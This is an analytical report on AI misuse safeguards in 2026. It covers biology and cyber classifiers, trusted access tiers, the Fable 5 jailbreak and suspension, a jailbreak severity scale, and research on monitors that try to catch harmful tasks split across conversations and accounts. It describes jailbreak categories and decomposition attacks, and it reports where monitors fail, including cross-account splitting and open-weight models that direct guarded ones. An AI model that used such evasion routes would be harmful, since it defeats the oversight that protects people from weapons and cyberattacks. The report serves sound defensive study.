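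The biologist also found "comically sloppy" errors, such as misidentified species, in BioMysteryBench, one of Anthropic's public biology tests. The errors are a reason to doubt how well the company can write detailed rules for biology. They are a weaker reason to doubt the broad block, which Anthropic justified with a different test, based on a gene therapy company's unpublished data.

Anthropic doesn't deny that the blocks hurt legitimate biologists. It responds that misuse could be catastrophic, that it will keep making the classifiers more precise, and that professionals should eventually get access by proving who they are.

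### Judging the user instead of the request

Trusted access programmes add information that a classifier can't get from a request. They also increase the share of the public classifier's blocks that are correct. In the example with 5,000 harmless blocks, suppose security professionals had sent 4,000 of the wrongly blocked requests and then moved to a separate programme. The public classifier would wrongly block only about 1,000 exchanges, and 8.7% of its blocks would be correct instead of 1.9%.

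OpenAI started its cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs. Anthropic was much more restrictive then. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview.

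Anthropic has since opened its programme to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
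| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

The checks get stricter as the permissions grow. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team must show evidence of its security programme and its testers' experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

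Approval removes only some of the blocks. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. The biology safeguards also stay in place. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may block permitted work even for approved users.

OpenAI now calls its cyber programme Daybreak Trusted Access. The Daybreak Blue tier is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and adults can apply as individuals. The Daybreak Red tier is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply. Users can't resell access to either tier or build it into products for customers.

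OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. An independent researcher can therefore get defensive permissions on Anthropic's strongest generally tested line of models, but not on OpenAI's newest Astra. Users also have to switch on the reduced refusals for each request, so approval doesn't automatically loosen the safeguards on the rest of their work.

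Both companies have separate programmes for biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September, in partnership with the US government. OpenAI made its dedicated model, GPT-Rosalind, available to eligible organisations worldwide that month, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Research and Discovery, each with its own biological safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how organisations qualify. Vetted organisations can also apply to use OpenAI's general models for biology.

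### When an approved user is the threat

A thief who takes over an approved account gets the same permissions as its owner. Criminals already steal logins in large numbers, as the ShinyHunters cases showed. Anthropic therefore requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days. Seven days is still a long time for attackers who can do their work within hours. Anthropic plans to stop allowing API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026, and to require phishing-resistant authentication.

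Some of this protection depends on applicants telling the truth, because they attest to their own controls. Anthropic's software enforces other controls, such as limits on the number of users and the age of keys. Higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. The protection is weaker on Team plans, where Defense Access covers every user in the organisation, so attackers may have reason to steal the accounts of employees who never do security work.

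Vetting works less well against people who intend harm but are honest about who they are. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic blocked the scientists in the five biology cases it disclosed in September. Real scientific credentials would help such people pass an identity check. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily in these cases and that no law provides a similar safeguard.

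Anthropic considers more than identity when it approves cyber users. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. It also describes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These checks can exclude legitimate defenders because of where they work or whom they serve, a different kind of false positive from a blocked request.

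Monitoring is the main protection after approval. The cyber programme normally requires users to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic is also introducing a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. Those staff might spot a thief or a rogue employee, but if the organisation itself is behind the misuse, Anthropic will have to rely on its automated detection.

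## How serious is a given jailbreak?

People who can't get into a trusted access programme may try a jailbreak instead. Some jailbreaks are far more dangerous than others. One might get Fable to answer a harmless question that its classifier would normally block, while another might let an intruder use the model at every stage of an attack. In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but it and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious it was.

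### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets answers that are probably harmless but are normally blocked as a safety margin, and sometimes answers to more ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on what it lets someone obtain. Classifiers can block harmless material along with dangerous material, so someone who bypasses one may still get nothing dangerous. Someone whose jailbreak yields one piece of dangerous information can do some harm, and someone with a jailbreak that works on any blocked request can do much more.

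An attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to find another jailbreak for each remaining stage of an attack or complete that stage without the model. A universal jailbreak can give the attacker nearly all of a strong model's ability.

A jailbreak's type doesn't fully determine how dangerous it is, however. A narrow jailbreak could reveal a serious unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, while a universal jailbreak that takes experts months to find may never reach a criminal.

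### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported Amazon's role the day after the government acted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), and Anthropic later confirmed it.

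On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison, a software developer, was running a program that checked Fable 5 every minute, and it showed that the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm.

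The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

### Was this jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the concern as a simple worry that if people can jailbreak a leading model into helping with cyberattacks, malicious actors could gain that ability.

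There was a case for acting quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials had little time to establish how much of that ability the jailbreak might unlock. Nobody could take back an exploit once criminals had it, whereas officials could restore access later.

Anthropic's main counterevidence was its finding that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If attackers could already get this help elsewhere, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop them.

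But these comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. They can't show whether the technique could have helped a stronger model find flaws in other software that weaker models would miss. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models is broader, and matching results on a few simple flaws can't establish it.

Government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment concerns the safeguards as a whole. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so it doesn't settle how dangerous this gap was.

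Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, examined the jailbreak independently. Kahn (2026) reports that she found it easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed any risk of attackers using the technique. Moussouris and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. The signatories have relevant expertise, though many also rely on these models for their work.

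Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives in remarks quoted by CyberScoop, citing the administration's hostility to Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls. Those are reasons for suspicion, but they aren't evidence of how officials made this decision.

Nothing in the public record suggests that the jailbreak was universal. Anthropic said that internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal one, and the model also withstood the July tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

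### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop variations. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them strong.

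The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If the jailbreak added nothing to what weaker models could do, the fix disrupted programmers' work while hardly hindering attackers. It may still have been worthwhile if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls.

After the model returned, Moussouris argued that oversensitive safeguards slow defenders down without fixing any software flaws. Her objection is strongest for flaws that attackers can find with other tools.

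### Four criteria for severity

Anthropic responded to the dispute by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CJS runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

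Capability gain, or uplift, measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if most of the model's answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.

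Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The relevant skill here is using language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak could greatly help expert hackers but be very hard to use, or the reverse.

Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps secret, gets 0.

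Anthropic adds the four scores to set the level. Adding makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk. If every point doubled it, for example, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be eight times as risky (2³). But repeated halving never reduces a risk to zero, so the scale needs a separate rule for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

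Assessors can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it for a jailbreak that has no quick fix, one that is worse when combined with another, or a narrow one that reveals a critical unknown flaw in widely used software.

The same jailbreak can score differently over time because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at that time, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have scored highly. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today.

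Better open-weight models will lower scores in the same way. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, compared with less than 16% for every leading closed model. As open-weight models become more capable, a jailbreak of a closed model will add less to what attackers can already do, so its score will fall even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous.

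### Scoring the Amazon jailbreak

| Criterion | Reported facts | Judgement still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit demonstration | Could the technique have found harder flaws in other software? |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws and produced exploit code for one | Were the flaws different enough to count as separate types? |
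| Ease of weaponisation | Moussouris found the technique easy | How much work would remain before a real attack? |
| Discoverability | The government knew of it within three days of the release, and press coverage followed | Should the score reflect the time before or after the publicity? |

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right and complete, the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. If assessors gave it even 1 point for capability gain, the scores for its ease and publicity would count as well. The result depends heavily on one judgement, for which Anthropic supplied most of the evidence. Independent testers could check that judgement by giving weaker models the same code without hints about the flaws, then trying the jailbreak on harder software.

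The exploit code is harder to classify. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treat finding a flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it, but they always treat developing exploits as high-risk. The one exploit demonstration therefore seems to go beyond a minor jailbreak, although its capability gain would be 0 if every other model could produce the same exploit. The demonstration may also have been far from a usable attack.

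The rule for finding flaws is also hard for a classifier to apply, because a request to look for flaws can read the same whether the code contains an easy flaw or one that only the strongest model could find.

### Who should decide the score?

The scale only partly limits a developer's discretion, because a company can't lower the final level but still chooses the four scores it is based on. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Anthropic had another reason in June, when it had two suspended products to restore.

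Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, support CJS and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. A biological version would need some changes, since turning a model's answer into a weapon takes laboratory work as well as skill with language models. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule that expert only with its leaders' approval, and would include the decision in published statistics. Eventually, they would like an outside organisation to grade reports for all developers.

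Developers can't grade jailbreaks that nobody reports to them. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected developers, and can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Its paid programme for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons is much more restrictive, and participants need permission to disclose even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed.

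Resilient Cyber also recommends that an independent body maintain the scale, perhaps a security standards group such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. The author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the concern about companies grading themselves is reasonable.

CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of software flaws, is another cautionary example. Resilient Cyber explains that its scores don't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The US cyber agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on those scores and uses a method that considers more context.

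Resilient Cyber would consider which systems and data the model can reach when rating a jailbreak's severity. That information is most useful when an outsider manipulates a company's own agent. A criminal who jailbreaks a public model can connect it to any tools and choose any target, so the developer can't know in advance what the model will reach. In that case, evidence that criminals are already using the jailbreak would be more useful. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms such a case.

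For agents, assessors can also grade what the model did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a scale that rates an agent's worst action from its logs. In one test, the scale showed that an agent had acted outside its permitted scope, even though the defence had appeared perfect because no attack fully succeeded. This grading requires a record of an attack or a realistic test, so it can't replace an early estimate of what a new jailbreak might do.

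### Later versions and adoption

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which largely overlap with Anthropic's criteria. The Forum lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, so the proposal could bring in Meta and OpenAI, two large developers that Anthropic hadn't named as partners in its draft. The list doesn't include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's comparison, or the Chinese companies that make leading open-weight models.

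A Forum proposal doesn't commit any member to using the scale, and governments would also have to trust the scores. A CJS-0 score assigned by Anthropic alone might not have reassured officials in June. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. If it also shares the jailbreaks, CAISI could measure the capability gain directly.

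## Can a classifier catch a harmful task split into harmless parts?

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time will usually miss a harmful task that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts. Researchers call this tactic decomposition. To detect it, a developer has to connect requests across conversations, days and sometimes accounts, which means analysing data that many customers don't want anyone to keep.

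A burglar could buy a ladder, gloves and a torch from three different shops. Each shopkeeper would be right to make the sale, and training them to spot burglars' equipment wouldn't help much, because nearly everyone who buys these things has a legitimate use for them.

Decomposition is a different problem from a jailbreak. A successful jailbreak produces forbidden content that the safeguards missed, so the developer can add the example to the training data and retrain. But a decomposed task can succeed even though the classifier may have labelled every exchange correctly. Retraining it to block the parts would also block the honest users who ask for the same things, and they greatly outnumber attackers.

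Attackers don't always split a task perfectly, however. Some parts still look suspicious, and the model or its classifiers may stop them.

### How well does splitting work?

Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2024 that an attacker could combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that doesn't, and get results that neither would give alone. Testing each model separately can therefore understate the danger. But Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that strong models didn't refuse the example tasks in that study, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to split them.

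Brown and colleagues therefore looked for questions that weak models got wrong, that well-guarded models refused, and that strong models could answer when willing. They generated 4,800 candidates, and only 50 biology questions passed every filter. They then compared asking directly, using four published jailbreaks, and splitting the questions:

| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct when split |
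|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting a task had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. Better defences against jailbreaks may therefore lead attackers to split tasks instead. Even so, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts and refused the rest.

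The scores probably overstate how much an attacker would learn. The questions were multiple choice, so some guesses would be right by chance. Brown and colleagues also had no independent answer key, and counted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it.

DecompBench, a newer test, gives agents whole tasks to carry out instead of questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the test's 253 harmful tasks, set in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and messaging. A language model split each task into three to nine parts, averaging six. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history after each part, as if a different user had made each request.

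| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused, six of the seven agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Fully completed, the same six agents | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Kothamasu and colleagues counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any part, so the refusal rate per part was even lower. If each of six parts were equally and independently likely to be refused, the six agents' refusal rates would imply a chance of about 1% to 3% per part.

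Three publicly available safety classifiers did no better. Shown each part by itself, they labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 parts agreed with each classifier at least 94% of the time, so the classifiers were mostly right about the parts taken individually.

Depending on the agent, 68% to 97% of failed split tasks failed because the agent lacked the skill to complete them. More capable agents might therefore succeed more often unless their safeguards also improve. But this isn't certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, a result the researchers attribute to overthinking.

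In a third experiment, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of delivering the same requests, testing nine models on two harmful goals in 1,080 runs. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the requests came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each came in a new conversation. The last increase matters most for monitoring, because a system that follows a whole conversation would have all the requests in the second case but not in the third.

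But splitting barely helped against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment tested only two goals, too few to show whether those models resist decomposition in general.

### Do the test tasks resemble real operations?

Attackers do split tasks. Brown and colleagues point out that the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign divided their intrusions into requests that each seemed plausible. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated work to others. Splitting also accounted for nearly all of Trajectory Labs' partial successes against Fable 5.1.

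DecompBench captures this general pattern, but its tasks are easier than real operations. The agent starts with access to the simulated company's systems, nobody is defending them, and an attacker who triggers a refusal doesn't risk losing an account. Most of the tasks are also short. OpenAI expects serious cyber misuse to take dozens or hundreds of turns, which would give both the attacker and the monitor many more chances to make a mistake. However, Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the number of parts and the success rate, at least up to nine parts.

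The tasks also cover a narrow range of subjects. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records, none involves laboratory work, and all are in English. DecompBench is good evidence that current agents don't recognise a harmful plan from its separate parts, but it can't show how often a criminal group or a weapons project would succeed.

Someone also has to know how to split the task. In DecompBench, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could split tasks for office systems. A novice with a difficult scientific goal might not know which parts are necessary or whether the answers fit together. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial struggled even though they could ask the models openly, and having to split the task would probably make the work harder.

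### What six requests can prove

If a single request reveals little, a developer can look at an account's history. Suppose that one account in 10,000 is malicious, and that a malicious account is three times as likely as an honest one to make a certain kind of request. The odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 9,999, and each such request multiplies them by three, provided that the requests are independent evidence. After n requests, the probability is:

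P = 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 9,999)

| Linked requests | Probability that the account is malicious |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 66% |
| 13 | 99.4% |

A single request provides almost no evidence of misuse. After six requests, the account is nearly 700 times as likely as an average one to belong to someone planning misuse, but its user is still probably honest.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. As before, a malicious account has a 60% chance of making each of the six requests and an honest account has a 20% chance. About 47 malicious accounts and 640 honest ones would make all six. The service could review these 687 accounts, but banning them automatically would punish about 14 honest users for every attacker. Flagging only these accounts would also miss the other 95% or so of malicious accounts.

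The 6.8% is also optimistic, because the requests are unlikely to be independent. An honest specialist with a reason to make one of them may well have the same reason to make the other five. Suppose that, after the first request, a malicious account is only 1.2 times as likely as an honest one to make each further request. All six together would then raise the probability that the account is malicious to only about 0.07%. The developer can't easily tell which figure is closer to the truth, because it has few confirmed attackers to learn from.

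An account's history is therefore most useful for deciding whether the account deserves more attention. A developer might apply stricter safeguards to a suspicious account, as OpenAI does, or have a person review it. A ban would usually need more specific evidence, such as a stolen password in the account's files or a request that is clearly harmful by itself.

### Monitors that follow a conversation or an account

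The simplest way to monitor across requests is to follow a single agent run from beginning to end. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI built a probe for this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe is recurrent, meaning it carries a summary of what it has processed so far from one token to the next, so earlier activity can affect how it scores a later step.

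The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. The researchers had set both to flag no more than 5% of harmless runs in a separate set of examples. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed the model's output by 0.6%, though it needed an extra graphics processor. A 5% false-positive rate would be far too high for automatic blocking, but it might be acceptable for choosing which runs to check more carefully.

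Timing also matters, because an alert may come too late if the agent has already finished. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores monitors on whether they flag a harmful run early, in time or late. Google's Gemma 4 model wrote nearly all of the test material, so real attacks may look different.

Following one run doesn't help when the parts are in separate conversations. For that, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and reads them together. They measured how often a detector ranked a harmful example above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5:

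| Detector | Single requests | User's most suspicious requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small classifier, trained on split tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Larger general model, Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The history helped the larger model much more, probably because it was better at working out how the requests fitted together. Both detectors did worse when harmful requests made up a smaller share of the user's activity. The single-request scores may also somewhat understate the detectors' accuracy. The researchers labelled a part as harmful if it came from a question that models refuse, so passing a part that was harmless by itself counted as an error.

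Isak and Dressman propose recording what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious each request seemed. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. For each conversation, the system marks every component that the user obtained with a 1 and the rest with a 0. It then combines the conversations with a logical "or", so that a component counts if it appears in any of them:

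inventory = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

With four components, for example, conversations marked 1000, 0000 and 0010 give an inventory of 1010, which means the user has two of the four. The system raises an alert once that share reaches a chosen level. Adding harmless conversations or repeating a request doesn't change the inventory. The inventory also reveals less than the conversations would.

But an inventory that never shrinks may be unfair to long-standing customers, because an honest professional could collect the components one at a time over several years, for unrelated projects. The method also can't detect an attack that the experts didn't list, and the version that Isak and Dressman describe tracks only one user account.

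### Linking separate accounts

An attacker who suspects that a developer is watching an account can open another. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for this problem in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They found that an ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, almost always caught a split attack when all the parts were in one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks spread across accounts.

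The system first gives each conversation a suspicion score. It then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and places the conversation in the group it most resembles. When a group contains enough suspicious conversations, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to a single attack. The system compares each new conversation with a summary of each group instead of with every earlier conversation, so it adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

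The researchers mixed simulated attacks with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
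| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking conversations helped in both cases, and in one comparison it cut the number of harmful steps before detection from about 37 to 25. But the monitor still missed a third of the attacks at the larger scale and blocked many honest users. In a sample with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, wrongly blocking 1.47% of the harmless ones means blocking about 400 conversations.

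Harmful conversations are probably much rarer in real traffic, so wrongly blocked conversations would outnumber harmful ones by a much wider margin. The researchers also say that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. These results support using such a monitor to choose cases for review, but not to block people automatically.

Six red-teamers who knew exactly how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that it sometimes put parts of the same attack in different groups, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in its memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse similar versions across accounts.

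### Keeping data for safety

All of these systems need some record of earlier requests. But many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer discards each request and answer after processing. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but cannot compare it with earlier ones.

Anthropic ended that arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, then deletes them unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, its staff can't read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

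Thirty days is long enough to cover the fast cyberattacks of 2026, some of which took only hours. It suits biology less well, because a project may last for months and an early request could be gone before a later one made it look suspicious.

The rule also caused problems for banks, hospitals and law firms, which often have a duty to keep information confidential. Sensitive conversations, once stored, might be stolen or obtained by court order. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until that was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention.

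The system, which entered public beta in November, keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitors analyse a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen logins. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that alerts go straight to the customer. Each alert, called a "Safety Case", contains no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec, so the customer's staff have to look up the conversations themselves.

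OpenAI took a similar approach. It keeps logs of most use of its programming interface for up to 30 days by default, but lets approved customers opt out. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read conversations that the classifiers flag.

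These systems protect privacy better than a central store does, but they make false alarms harder to resolve. In the example above, only about one in 15 accounts with six suspicious requests was malicious, and a reviewer would probably have to read the conversations to find out which. If only the customer can read them, the customer has to do that work. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer's security team has another queue of alerts to staff. A large bank can probably manage this more easily than a small company.

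Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate for its new system. The best published figures therefore come from research monitors tested on simulated traffic, and those figures can't show whether the commercial systems catch enough misuse to justify the data they use.

### What no single company can see

Even perfect monitoring by one developer would cover only the requests sent to its own models. An attacker can send some parts of a task to Claude and others to ChatGPT, and run the rest on an open-weight model at home. Each company would have an incomplete history, and no developer would have a record of the part done at home.

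In the 2026 study of linked accounts, an open-weight model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises by itself. It solved 36.7–40% of them when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, which never received the whole task. The open-weight model, which held the full plan, could have run on the attacker's own computer, where OpenAI could not monitor it.

The record can be incomplete even for one company's models. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the new safeguards and keeps the data within its systems. Anthropic's announcement says detection works best across time and accounts, but it doesn't explain whether the monitors can connect different customers' conversations.

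Splitting a task between accounts and companies creates difficulties for the attacker. Brown and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that each new account may need a new payment method or identity check, and that switching between accounts can look unusual. The attacker must also still send the hardest parts to one of the few companies with the strongest models, which could notice them. As open-weight models improve, however, those companies' records will contain less of each task.

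## What do classifiers leave to other defences?

A classifier can block only the requests that reach it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer sends no requests to the model's developer, and other attackers use services with weak safeguards or other people's accounts. Other defences have to deal with this misuse. Some limit what a model learns, and others stop an attacker who already has a model's help, for example when they order DNA or try to break into a computer.

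### Misuse that classifiers don't reach

AISI points out that classifiers, monitoring and account bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and a developer permanently loses that control when it publishes the weights. Refusal training stays in the weights until someone removes it. It barely slowed AISI's tests of the leading open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

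These models are also cheap. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At advertised prices, each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the other pair, each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Specialised biology models have even fewer safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models. A protein model usually receives a sequence instead of a sentence, so it has no stated purpose to judge and can't refuse a request as a chatbot can.

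Some commercial services offer little more resistance. In FAR.AI's July tests, public techniques were enough to produce universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in several domains.

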